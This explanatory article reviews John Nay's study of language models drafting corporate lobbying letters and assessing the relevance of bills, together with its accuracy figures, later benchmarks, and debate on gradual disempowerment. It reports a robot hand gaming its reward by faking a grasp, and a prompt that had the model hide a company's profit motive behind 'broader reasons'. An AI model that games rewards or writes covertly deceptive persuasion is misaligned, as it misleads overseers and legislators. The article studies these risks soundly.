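# John Nay's "Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists"

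## What is the paper, and where did it come from?

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) is a short essay by John Nay, a computer scientist who was then a fellow at CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics. Nay tested whether a language model, an AI system trained on text to continue or answer the text it receives, could do some of a corporate lobbyist's work. He gave two OpenAI models descriptions of companies and of bills in the US Congress, and asked whether each bill could affect the company. If the model answered yes, it then drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. The newer model was right about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for answering "no" every time and 52% for the older model. Nay believed that AI systems could learn what a society values from its laws, and that this could help with alignment, the problem of making AI act in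 accordance with human intentions and values. He worried that AI might eventually influence those laws itself, which would make them a less reliable guide to what people value.

### John Nay and CodeX

Nay had been trying for years to predict by computer what Congress would do. He interned with the Majority Leader of the House of Representatives and founded a company, Skopos Labs, with two law professors, according to a Stanford Law School speaker's biography written while he was at Vanderbilt University. Skopos and the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer built tools that estimate a bill's chance of passing, according to *John Nay*, a profile by the legal research company Fastcase.

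Nay had earlier tried to forecast which of 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015 would become law, in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016). He trained one model on the wording of bills that had passed and another on the wording of bills that had failed, then checked which fitted a new bill's sentences better. Other models used only circumstances, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. When he combined both kinds of evidence, using only what was available at introduction, a bill that later passed had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one that failed. Using the latest text of each bill raised this to 96%, but that test is easier. Since 87% of bills never change after introduction, a changed text is already a sign that the bill has advanced.

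Nay also warned in that study against judging such forecasts by accuracy alone, because a model that predicts failure for every bill is right 96% of the time but misses every bill that becomes law. His 2023 test has a milder form of the same problem, since "not relevant" is the right answer for about seven in ten of its bill-company pairs.

By January 2023 Nay was leading a project at CodeX on using law to align AI. He also had a post at New York University, where he created the law school's first AI course, according to Stanford Law School's biography of him, *John Nay*. He had also co-founded Brooklyn Investment Group, which made AI-based investment software. The asset manager Nuveen has since bought Brooklyn, according to a later version of the biography.

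In 2023 Nay also founded Norm Ai, a New York company that turns regulations into AI agents, programs that check whether a firm's conduct complies with the rules. Norm Ai describes its vision as "AI aligned with democratically-determined law", which is close to the idea that Nay wrote the lobbying essay to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024) reported that when the company announced its first $11.1 million of funding, Nay said public law was the only way to embed society's values in AI. The company later became a research partner of CodeX, which Stanford's law school and computer science department run jointly, according to *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance*. Nay therefore now has a commercial stake in the view that AI should take its values from law, but he had argued for it before the company's launch.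 The essay relies on his long article *Law Informs Code*, which a law journal had already accepted.

### Bills, lobbyists and prompts

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill in Congress. That member is the bill's sponsor, and colleagues who sign on are cosponsors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the bill normally goes next to a committee with authority over its subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing or a "markup", the meeting at which members vote on amendments. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and only about 4% become law. A company that wants a change early on might well write to the sponsor, as Nay's models did, but the chair often has more say over what happens next.

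The Congressional Research Service, a part of the Library of Congress, also writes the official summary of each bill. It has done so since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). Its analysts then label the bill with one of 32 policy areas and any number of about a thousand narrower subject terms, according to *Find Bills by Subject and Policy Area*, a guide to the Congress.gov website. Nay gave his models the title, summary and subjects of each bill, but not its text. A clause that matters to only one company could easily be left out of these. Bills also change after they are introduced. In an example from Nay's 2016 study, the Affordable Care Act, the 906-page health insurance law of 2010, started out as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, so judging its relevance on the day it was introduced would not have helped a health insurer.

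Corporate lobbyists try to influence legislators and regulators on a company's behalf, either as employees or as hired outsiders. A lot of the job is finding the few bills, among the thousands pending at any time, that could cost the client money. The rest is persuasion, through meetings with legislators and their staff, testimony at hearings, proposed wording, and letters. *Which bills are lobbied?* (Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, 2020), using figures from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets, reports that US lobbying spending reached about $3.55 billion in 2010, more than campaign contributions. Nay's test covers finding relevant bills and one small part of the persuasion. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, a blog post for Stanford, Nay conceded that campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the language tasks he tested.

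Nay took his information about each company from its 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It describes what the company sells, to whom, and usually which regulations affect it. This is much less than a lobbyist knows about a client. Nay expected much higher accuracy with more information, but he provided only the minimum so that he could compare one model with another.

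The models work by predicting the next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt. Nay wrote one prompt template, and his program filled in the details of each bill and company. In the template, he cast the model as a lobbyist and asked for a YES or NO, an explanation, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. He included no worked examples. This differs greatly from his earlier research, in which he needed bills with known outcomes from four Congresses, or eight years, before he could make a first forecast. Here he replaced the training data with a paragraph of instructions and needed his labeled pairs of bills and companies only to check the answers. The models could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an official summary was too long, the model first wrote a shorter one.

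The paper's timing explains why Nay tested two models that are now long obsolete. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by January it "dominated internet conversations" (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). But ChatGPT was then only a website, which made it impractical for sending hundreds of prompts. Nay instead used text-davinci-003, which he also calls GPT-3.5, a closely related model that OpenAI had released at about the same time and that researchers could query from code. He compared it with its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which had led most language benchmarks until a few weeks before.

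### Automated influence before ChatGPT

Slobozhan and his co-authors had already applied machine learning to lobbying in 2020, for a different purpose. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of about 54,000 bills that appeared in lobbying records from that of about 48,500 that did not. They assumed that lobbying affects a bill's wording, for instance by adding provisions that shelter an industry from competition. The best classifier was right for 78% of the bills, in a sample split almost evenly between the two groups. When they counted a bill as lobbied only if it had at least 50 recorded instances of lobbying, accuracy rose to 88%.

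It is less clear that the classifiers had found traces of lobbying. Their sample contains 3,934 commemorative bills without lobbying and only 414 with it, while health bills with lobbying outnumber those without it two to one. A classifier could therefore do well just by identifying a bill's topic. Still, the researchers hoped that regulators could use the method to find undisclosed lobbying. Nay's system would work for the lobbyist, and has the narrower task of determining whether a particular bill matters to a particular company.

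Nay also cites the flooding of public comment systems. A federal agency that proposes a rule must invite public comments and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign with funding from the broadband industry had sent millions of them in support of repeal, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Half a million fake letters also went to Congress, according to The Republic's *NY AG*.

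None of this took much technology. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how the largest batches came from search-and-replace templates. A sentence with eight slots and three interchangeable phrases for each slot yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. The weakness is that analysts can find the template afterwards, as they did in 2017.

Weiss showed in 2019 that a language model removes this weakness. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on genuine comments. He wrote a program to submit the model's comments to a federal website that was collecting them on changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program, in Idaho. The program submitted 1,001 comments in four days, 55% of all the website received, before Weiss stopped it and withdrew them. He then asked 108 people to label a selection of comments as human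 or machine-written. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They were online workers with a little practice, so the result doesn't show how well officials who read such comments for a living would do.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center doubted in January 2023 that ChatGPT would cause new kinds of trouble for public comments, given the safeguards agencies already had. That may be true of comments without being true of Nay's letters, which go to a member of Congress in a real company's name and wouldn't depend on volume or a false identity for their effect. The letters are also much easier to produce than Weiss's comments were, because Nay only had to write an instruction, while Weiss had to collect earlier examples and retrain a model on them.

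### Seven versions in a month

Nay revised the essay a good deal in its first weeks. Stanford's listing of *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* gives 2 January 2023 as the publication date. Nay posted version 1 to a public preprint server on 3 January, the blog post followed on 6 January, and version 7, the last, came out on 28 January. He also released the code.

Version 1 opens with the principle that making law is for humans. Nay treated this principle as less settled in the blog post, where he wrote that AI should "stop short" of making law but then asked what counts as making law and when a helpful tool becomes a key input to legislation. He also asked for the first time how lobbying disclosure law should change in response, and he kept that question in the final version.

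Nay also changed his account of how human oversight might decline. The blog post describes only "a slow creep" toward less human oversight of automated policy analysis and of letters to officials. In the later abstracts, firms "have an incentive" to reduce that oversight. This is a stronger claim because it gives the decline a cause that would affect every company at once, presumably the cost of having people check the work. Nay offered no evidence for this claim beyond its plausibility.

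Nay became more careful about what he claimed the models could do. The blog post describes AI as augmenting human lobbyists. The later abstracts add that it does so for a small part of their daily tasks, and in version 7 Nay states that AI cannot do most of a lobbyist's job. He also predicted in an intermediate abstract that performance on lobbying tasks "will continue to improve", but dropped that sentence from the final abstract. The main conclusion in the body of version 7 is about how fast language models are improving and what that may mean for lobbying.

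In the last version, Nay also thought that AI lobbying of state and local governments could attract less notice than federal lobbying and might have much more effect. He added that some lawmakers already received more constituent mail than they could handle. He compared the situation to students using ChatGPT for homework while teachers tried to catch them, but with higher stakes and lobbyists who may have more resources than legislators. He suggested that governments might be helped by DetectGPT, a method for recognizing machine-written text that other researchers had published the same month, but acknowledged that such methods might work only for a time.

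## How well did the models do a lobbyist's tasks?

Nay rewrote much of his argument during January 2023 but barely changed the test. For each bill and company, his program shortened the bill's summary if necessary, judged whether the bill mattered to the company, and wrote a letter if it did. Nay measured only how well the program judged whether bills mattered.

### From bill to letter

When the model shortened a summary, the later steps used only the short version, so any provision cut at this stage was lost, even if it mattered to the company.

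Nay then gave the model the details of the bill and the company and asked whether the bill was "at least somewhat relevant", meaning that it could affect the company if it became law. This standard is easy to meet, since many bills could affect a large company a little. The model had to answer YES or NO first, then explain its answer, then give its confidence score.

Nay asked the model to answer first and then give the "step-by-step reasoning" behind its answer. A language model writes from beginning to end and can't go back, so its explanation justified an answer it had already given. The model might have scored higher if it had reasoned first.

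Nay didn't score the models' explanations. In an example from version 1 of *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, text-davinci-003 judged a bill on Medicare drug prices relevant to Alkermes, a drug company whose products treat addiction and schizophrenia. Its first reason was that the bill addresses those two conditions, which seems unlikely for a bill about drug prices. In the example that Nay published with his code, the explanation mentions only the drug prices. The model answered YES with a confidence of 95 both times.

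Whenever the model answered YES, the program sent a new prompt asking for a "very persuasive letter" to the bill's sponsor, signed by the company's general counsel, its chief lawyer. This prompt repeated the details of the bill and the company but left out the model's explanation, and it presented the bill's relevance as a fact. After a wrong YES, the model therefore had to write as if the company had a stake in a bill that didn't concern it.

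### What 75% accuracy means

Nay checked the answers against 485 hand-labeled bill-company pairs. The bill was not relevant to the company in 344 of these, so always answering "no", the majority baseline, gives an accuracy of 70.9%. In the final version of the essay, text-davinci-003 reached 75.1%, or about 364 correct answers, and text-davinci-002 reached 52.2%, or about 253. The figures in version 1 were nearly the same, at 75.3% and 51.8%.

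The newer model therefore beat the baseline by only about 20 pairs. The baseline gets every irrelevant bill right and every relevant one wrong, so a model gains a point on it for each relevant bill it flags and loses a point for each irrelevant one it flags. If every answer was a clear yes or no, the newer model's correct "yes" answers outnumbered its wrong ones by about 20.

How useful that is depends on how often the model answered "yes", which we can't tell from its accuracy. The table shows three possibilities that all give 75.1% accuracy. Its last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant pairs and the accuracy on irrelevant pairs. Always answering "no" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

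| "Yes" answers | Right | Wrong | Share of the 141 relevant pairs found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 21% | 59% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 43% | 65% |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 78% | 76% |

Every "yes" led to a letter. If the model said "yes" 100 times, 40 of its letters concerned bills that were irrelevant to the company, and it missed 81 relevant bills. It still clearly did better than chance. 60% of its "yes" answers were right, whereas random ones would have been right 29% of the time, because only 29% of the pairs were relevant.

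A lobbyist who wanted a reading list would probably prefer the model in the bottom row, because skimming 90 irrelevant bills is dull but missing an important one could be expensive. A company that sent the letters automatically might prefer the top row, because sending 90 pointless letters to Congress would hurt its reputation. Accuracy gives missed bills and false alarms equal weight, so it is a poor measure for either use.

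The older model got about 91 fewer pairs right than the baseline, so its wrong "yes" answers outnumbered its right ones by about that many. Nay took the jump from 52% to 75% as a sign of how quickly language models were improving. That may be true, but some of the jump could come from the newer model's greater reluctance to say "yes". If text-davinci-002 had flagged all 141 relevant bills along with 232 irrelevant ones, its accuracy would still be 52%, but its balanced accuracy would be 66%, slightly better than the newer model's in the first two rows of the table. There's no reason to think this happened, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out. Nay also drew his "clear trend" from only two models, which were consecutive releases from one company.

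The labels add to the uncertainty. The 20-pair gain is about 4% of the data, so a few debatable labels could change its size. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of legal tests for language models that includes Nay's data, shows how hard the labeling can be. One example pairs the airline Alaska Air Group with the Fly Smart Act, a bill that would make federal employees fly coach on most official trips and stop them using military aircraft for domestic ones. The airline might lose a few first-class fares and gain a few passengers. Whether this makes the bill "at least somewhat relevant" is a judgment call, and each pair has just one label.

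The same example shows how little information the models had for judging a bill's effect on a company. The description of the airline consists of sentences from its 10-K about a merger with Virgin America, adjusted net income and regional flights, and one of the sentences breaks off partway through. Nay was probably right that better information would have helped, though he didn't test this.

### Confidence scores

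A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Nay called text-davinci-003 "relatively well calibrated" because its accuracy was higher when it was more confident. The model gave a confidence above 90 for 433 of its 485 answers, and 79% of those were right.

The model was overconfident by the usual definition. It should have been right on at least 390 of the 433 confident answers, but it was right on about 342. Those answers include about 91 of its 121 mistakes, so a lobbyist who checked only the less confident answers would have missed about three-quarters of the errors.

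The confidence scores were somewhat informative. The model got about 364 pairs right overall, which means only about 22 of its 52 less confident answers were correct, and reversing all 52 would have improved its score. But 52 is a small number, and comparing 79% with 75% isn't entirely fair to the baseline. If the confident answers mostly concerned bills that were obviously irrelevant, always answering "no" would also have scored above 71% on them.

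The older model was confident much less often. It gave a score above 90 for only 41 pairs, and got 83% of them right. (In version 1 this was 75% of 44 pairs, which suggests that results from such small samples are unstable.) On the other pairs it was right about half the time. Its confident answers seem to have been about as reliable as the newer model's, but there were so few of them that Nay considered the result "close to useless".

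### Two letters for Alkermes

Nay published two letters about the Medicare Negotiation and Competitive Licensing Act of 2019, both in the name of Alkermes. The bill would have required Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices with manufacturers. If negotiations over a drug failed, "competitive licensing" would have let other companies make it.

In the original letter, the model had Alkermes support both measures. It wrote that competitive licensing would help keep prices "in check", and asked only for additional incentives for drug companies to negotiate. Alkermes had two main products on the market and little apparent reason to pay a lobbyist to ask for lower prices and more competitors. In *llm-lobbyist*, his published code and notes, Nay (2023) acknowledged that the letter didn't argue for changes that suited the company, but pointed out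 that he had never asked the model to oppose the bill.

He then added several sentences to the prompt, describing the company as generally averse to regulation and intent on maximizing its profits, and asking for substantial changes that would benefit it. He also told the model not to reveal this motive, and to say that it was suggesting the changes "for broader reasons".

The revised letter is closer to what a drug company might send. It asks Medicare to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating, which would tend to push prices up. Its stated reasons are that prices should be "fair and reasonable" and that companies need an incentive to keep investing in research. As instructed, it doesn't mention profits.

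Nay thought this letter was closer to what he would expect from the company's lobbyist, and took it as evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. It is an improvement, but still weak. It begins by supporting the bill, and doesn't mention competitive licensing, which could be the greater threat to Alkermes. It also asks Medicare to consider the cost of helping patients who can't afford the drug, without making clear whether this should raise or lower the price. And it drops the only specific facts about Alkermes in the original letter, the names of its two products and the conditions they treat. It wouldn't tell a congressional aide how the bill might affect this company in particular.

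The model also didn't come up with the hidden motive by itself. It argued for the company's profits only when Nay told it to, and otherwise wrote something closer to a letter from a patients' group. So the letters are evidence that the model would follow such an instruction, but little evidence of what it would do without one.

The letters are also just two examples, which Nay chose himself. No one rated them, compared them with letters by human lobbyists, or tested whether they would persuade anyone.

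### Did the models improve?

Nay released his data so that other researchers could test their own systems on it, and it soon became one of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection built by Nay and 39 other contributors. The task's web page, Hazy Research's *corporate_lobbying*, lists 500 pairs and has one sentence on their origin: "This data was manually labeled." Guha and colleagues used 490 of the pairs for testing, and 145 of those were relevant.

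They ran 20 models on the task in mid-2023, again without worked examples, and reported balanced accuracy. GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, scored 81.7%, Anthropic's Claude-1 scored 75.8%, and text-davinci-003 scored 59.1%. None of the 17 smaller open models scored above 55.9%. One scored only 26.2%, far worse than guessing, presumably because any answer other than a plain yes or no was counted as wrong.

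Nay's prediction therefore came true within months, at least for the relevance task. Text-davinci-003 scored about 9 points above guessing, and GPT-4 about 32. Balanced accuracy is also a better basis for comparison than Nay's own scores, because a model can't raise it just by answering "no" more often.

The 59.1% also hints at how text-davinci-003 did on Nay's original test. If the model behaved there as it did in LegalBench, the top row of the table is the closest match, and it would have answered "yes" only about 40 times and missed nearly four in five relevant bills. This is a rough guess because the prompts were different. For example, Guha and colleagues left out the bills' subject labels and cut off each answer at the end of its first line. They regarded their scores as a lower bound, because better prompts might raise the same models' scores.

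Even with GPT-4's accuracy, many letters could be about bills that didn't matter to the company. If it was equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant bills, it would have found about 118 of the 145 relevant ones but also flagged about 63 of the 345 irrelevant ones. Because most of the bills were irrelevant, even this fairly low rate of false alarms would have meant that more than a third of its letters were about irrelevant bills.

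Later models' performance is harder to quantify because later evaluations mostly report the lobbying task as part of an average. Liang, Mai and colleagues included five LegalBench tasks in *HELM Lite*, a slimmed-down version of Stanford's general test suite for language models. A file listing from Stanford NLP (2024) shows a run of the lobbying task with GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, in June 2024. But when Liang and colleagues announced the suite, they gave only an overall result for the legal tasks, on which GPT-4 came first. They also marked down models that gave the right answer in the wrong format, so their results partly measure how well models follow formatting instructions.

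The most recent figures come from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work. On its *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard, updated in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56%, and a model listed as GPT 3.5 has 64.37%. These are averages over many legal tasks, most of which have nothing to do with lobbying, so neither is a score on Nay's test.

Vals AI also reports that the best models score about 92% on issue-spotting, the category that includes the lobbying task. This is a closer measure, but the other 16 issue-spotting tasks in LegalBench all involve sorting posts from an online legal advice forum by area of law, so a model's average for the category can differ from its score on the lobbying task. In 2023 Claude-1 averaged 58.1% on issue-spotting, about 18 points below its score on the lobbying task, while GPT-4's two figures were almost the same.

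The best models of 2026 are very likely better at Nay's task than GPT-4 was. They can also process far more text, so there is now little reason to shorten a summary or leave out the bill itself. But Nay's data may not show how much better they are. The labels have been on the public web since January 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Some pairs are also borderline, so a model that scored close to 100% would partly be reproducing one labeler's judgment calls.

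None of these scores measure how well models write to legislators. Nay returned to lobbyists' writing in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), a paper he co-authored on models that draft amendments in a company's interest.

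## Would AI lobbying make law a worse guide to human values?

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay suggested that lobbying might be "the first crack" through which AI gains influence over law. His worry about alignment doesn't depend on how well the two models scored.

The argument has five premises, though Nay doesn't number them:

1. AI needs a legitimate source of information about what a society values.
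2. Law is such a source, because legislation expresses citizens' values and their attitudes to risk.
3. Companies will hand more of their lobbying to AI, with less human oversight, because it is cheaper and faster.
4. AI lobbying could shift policy away from what citizens want, even if no AI system has goals of its own.
5. AI that learns values from law would then learn from a source that AI had altered.

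Nay concluded that significant AI influence on law would disrupt the only known democratically legitimate way of aligning AI with society.

### Law as information

The first two premises come from Nay's article *Law Informs Code* (2022), which starts from a problem in training AI systems. Developers reward good actions in a limited set of situations and hope that the system will act well in others. They can't list every situation, so the reward always leaves out something people care about. In one of Nay's examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human judging its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

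Lawyers face a similar problem, because the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen between them, and legislators can't predict every case their statutes will cover. Over centuries, lawyers have developed flexible standards and methods of interpretation for unforeseen cases, and courts have left a huge record of how to apply them. Nay wanted AI to learn how to carry out one person's vague instructions from contracts and from duties such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. He wanted it to learn what society doesn't want it to do to everyone else from statutes and regulations. AI lobbying threatens mainly the statutes and regulations, because letters to Congress won't do much to change centuries of contract cases.

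Nay argued for teaching AI law rather than ethics because philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is right, and no procedure exists for choosing one that everybody affected would accept, or for revising it as views change. Legislatures and courts already have such procedures. He also thought that companies would willingly build AI around the law because they fear liability, but might drop an ethical restraint that cost them money. He conceded that law partly reflects who has held political power, and that it doesn't cover many things people value.

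Nay relied on the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams for the claim that legislation carries information about values. Both study the expressive function of law, which is what a statute communicates apart from the penalties it imposes. Sunstein's example is the Endangered Species Act, which has become a symbol of a certain view of how people should treat nature. McAdams's examples include attitudes to risk. Legislators who ban phone use while driving, for instance, may reveal a belief that it causes accidents.

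McAdams also compared legislation to a collection of polls. Legislators who misjudge public opinion can lose their seats, so they study polls closely and learn which to trust. A statute is therefore "a handy aggregation of the polling data on which the legislators relied". Nay thought legislation was better than the polls themselves, which cover only mainstream issues, don't exist at the local level, and give different results when the wording changes.

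Nay also cites a paper by Dharmapala and McAdams that applies Condorcet's jury theorem to legislatures. The theorem says that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. For example, if each of the 435 members of the House has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether some practice is dangerous, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

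By the same arithmetic, a small amount of influence could matter. If lobbying lowered every member's chance of being right from 55% to 48%, the majority would be right only about 20% of the time. Real legislators don't judge independently, since they follow parties and talk to each other, so these numbers exaggerate both how reliable the House is and how easily lobbying could make it unreliable. Nay worries about gradual influence but doesn't give a mechanism for it. The calculation provides one, because it shows that a slight push in the same direction on many legislators can do more damage than a large error by a few of them.

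### Does legislation reflect what citizens believe?

Nay's essay says that legislation is "currently largely reflective of citizen beliefs". He makes the same claim in *Law Informs Code*, but first concedes that special interest groups can influence the legislative process. The essay omits this concession, which is odd in a paper about lobbying. In both places Nay supports the claim with McAdams's reasoning about why legislators would want to follow public opinion, but offers no data on whether they do.

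The best-known evidence points the other way. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Middle-income support predicted policy fairly well on its own, but it predicted almost nothing once they controlled for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, which both still mattered a good deal. Business groups' positions were slightly negatively correlated with what average citizens wanted.

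Other political scientists have disputed what this means. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir argued that the statistical model explains very little of the variation in outcomes, and that it could miss real middle-class influence because middle-income and affluent people have such similar preferences. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals in the same data. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

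This dispute is mostly about whether ordinary people influence policy or just happen to agree with those who do. Nay's argument only needs statutes to match what people want, whatever the reason, because that is enough for an AI to learn what people want by reading them. If middle-income and affluent people agree on nine proposals in ten, legislation could be informative about what both groups want even if only the affluent had any influence. So Gilens and Page's result weakens Nay's second premise less than it first seems to.

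It does more to weaken McAdams's explanation, which is that statutes match public opinion because legislators fear voters. If that is right, the match should survive a good deal of lobbying. But if statutes match public opinion because affluent people happen to want similar things, nothing keeps them matched when companies want something else. An AI would also most need guidance where groups disagree, since it could learn uncontroversial values almost anywhere.

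A separate problem is that much lobbying aims to stop bills, and a bill that dies in committee leaves no statute for an AI to learn from. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Nay takes from McAdams the example of a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers. When Nay wrote, Congress had never passed an explicit ban, though polls had shown majority support for years. The federal protection came from a 2020 Supreme Court decision about a 1964 statute. Nay remarks in a footnote that the law's silence is itself useful information, but it would often mislead an AI.

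Law is therefore a noisy source of information about human values, and its errors probably favor organized and wealthy interests. It may still be better than the alternatives. Nay rightly points out that surveys and developers' own opinions lack an authoritative way to settle disagreements, and this holds even if legislation doesn't accurately reflect public opinion. But a statute can be legitimate and still be weak evidence of what most people think.

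### Human lobbying as the baseline

Companies have lobbied for generations. Nay implies that this has made law only a slightly worse guide to human values, but that AI could make it much worse. In *Law Informs Code* he recommends making law more faithful to citizens' views by reducing regulatory capture (an industry's control of its own regulator), "illegal lobbying", and the impact of AI on law-making, but he doesn't list legal lobbying by people.

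Nay's choice of baseline has the same gap. In version 1 of the essay, he describes the danger as AI pushing policy away from what "traditional human-driven policy activities" would have pursued, a phrase that could include voting and campaigning. In the blog post a few days later, he wrote "lobbying activities" instead, which makes what human lobbyists would have pursued the standard.

Judging AI lobbying by whether it moves policy away from what human lobbying would have produced gives strange results. Suppose a tenants' group uses AI to write its first competent letters to Congress, and housing policy moves closer to what most people want. Policy has departed from the baseline, but law has become a better guide to people's values. If a drug company's AI does exactly what its human lobbyists did before, policy hasn't departed from the baseline, however bad the lobbying was for the public.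 Nay's argument works better if the standard is what citizens want, but human lobbying can also fail that standard.

AI could still make lobbying less restrained than it is now. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. They also argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work. Lobbying fits this argument quite well, since a company has to pay human lobbyists for every hour, and occasionally one will refuse an assignment or talk to a reporter. These restraints are weak, but an AI system that drafts whatever its user requests removes them.

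### Human intentions and citizen intentions

In the abstract of the essay's final version, Nay worries about AI influencing law in ways that don't directly extend "human intentions". In the introduction, he writes "citizen intentions" instead. He doesn't comment on the difference, but it matters because an AI that does exactly what a company's executives ask is extending human intentions, and may still push the law away from what citizens want.

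The two letters for Alkermes show how much serving a client can differ from serving citizens. The first, which supported lower drug prices, arguably served citizens better than the company, and the second did the reverse. Making the model more faithful to its client also made its lobbying worse for citizens.

Nay's fourth premise contains two dangers. One is unintended drift. If thousands of companies use the same few models, and those models share a slant, the letters they draft could push legislators in a direction that nobody chose. Nay emphasizes this danger, which he says doesn't require an AI with ambitions. The other danger is that AI could give powerful people more power by doing what they want. Nay warned of this in *Law Informs Code*, where he wrote that aligning AI with individual users could make the wider world less safe, because it might end up "maximizing the welfare of a small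 group of powerful people".

The two dangers need different remedies. Better-behaved models would reduce drift, and so would having a lawyer read each letter before it goes out. Neither would address concentrated power, since the lawyer works for the company and the model is working as intended. That danger calls for limits on influence itself, whether a person or a model writes the letters. Kulveit and colleagues similarly conclude that, in society as a whole, aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop people from gradually losing influence.

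Nay also grants that AI lobbying has benefits. It could spare people routine work and leave them more time to think about how to put policy goals into practice. It could also make lobbying cheaper, which he thinks might help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organizations.

The effect of lower costs is less clear. Suppose a competent letter costs $2,000 and AI cuts this to $2. A company with $1 million to spend could go from 500 letters to 500,000, and a charity with $10,000 from five to 5,000. The company still sends 100 times as many. The poorest groups gain the most, since a group with $500 could afford no letters before and can now send 250. But congressional offices can't read a thousand times as much mail, and if letters become nearly worthless, personal access and campaign donations will matter more.

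### Will companies stop checking?

Nay supported his third premise only by pointing to an incentive. Kulveit and colleagues give a fuller argument. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that let AI decide, and they expect AI to eventually work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. They add that companies made richer by AI can use their wealth to shape policy in favor of further automation, which would make them richer still. Their argument is also about incentives, and it covers the whole economy rather than lobbying in particular.

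The pressure to remove human review seems to vary across lobbying tasks. Competition should push companies to automate the search for relevant bills, since a machine can scan every legislature in the country and a mistake does little harm. Companies have more reason to keep reviewing letters to members of Congress, because a general counsel can read one in a few minutes and an embarrassing letter could harm a relationship that took years to build. The pressure to stop checking is probably stronger where the volume is high and relationships matter less, as with comments to agencies.

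People may also react before they lose much influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption weakens the scenarios if AI lobbying is visible, because voters and legislators could restrict it, but less so if AI lobbying looks just like ordinary lobbying.

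### Will AI learn from the altered law?

AI lobbying can harm alignment in the way Nay describes only if developers use law to teach AI what people value. So far they do this to a limited extent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys how law enters AI development. Models train on large collections of statutes and court decisions. OpenAI's specification requires its models to comply with applicable law, and the first version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for its Claude models, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But companies write these documents themselves, and Kolt and colleagues conclude that current systems aren't generally designed to comply with the law.

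Researchers have become more interested in treating law as a set of limits on what AI may do. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal. Nay had already cited O'Keefe's earlier posts on the idea in *Law Informs Code*. A law-following AI would still lobby, because lobbying is legal, and lobbying could do more direct harm under this approach than under Nay's. If a company got Congress to weaken a pollution rule, an AI that learns values from law would receive one misleading piece of evidence among many, while an AI limited only by the rule would then be allowed to pollute more.

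If law guides powerful AI, the incentive to lobby would also grow, because changing one statute could change the behavior of every AI system that follows it. Nay wrote that in this case taking part in politics to improve the law "takes on even more meaning", but a company that wants to make the law worse would have more reason to lobby too.

Kolt and colleagues describe nearly the same circular problem as Nay. They write that if AI helps shape the laws that govern AI, the subjects of the law in effect write their own law without legitimate authority, which they compare to regulatory capture. They cite *Law Informs Code* but not the lobbying essay, and they are mostly concerned with AI doing official work, such as drafting legislation and writing judicial opinions.

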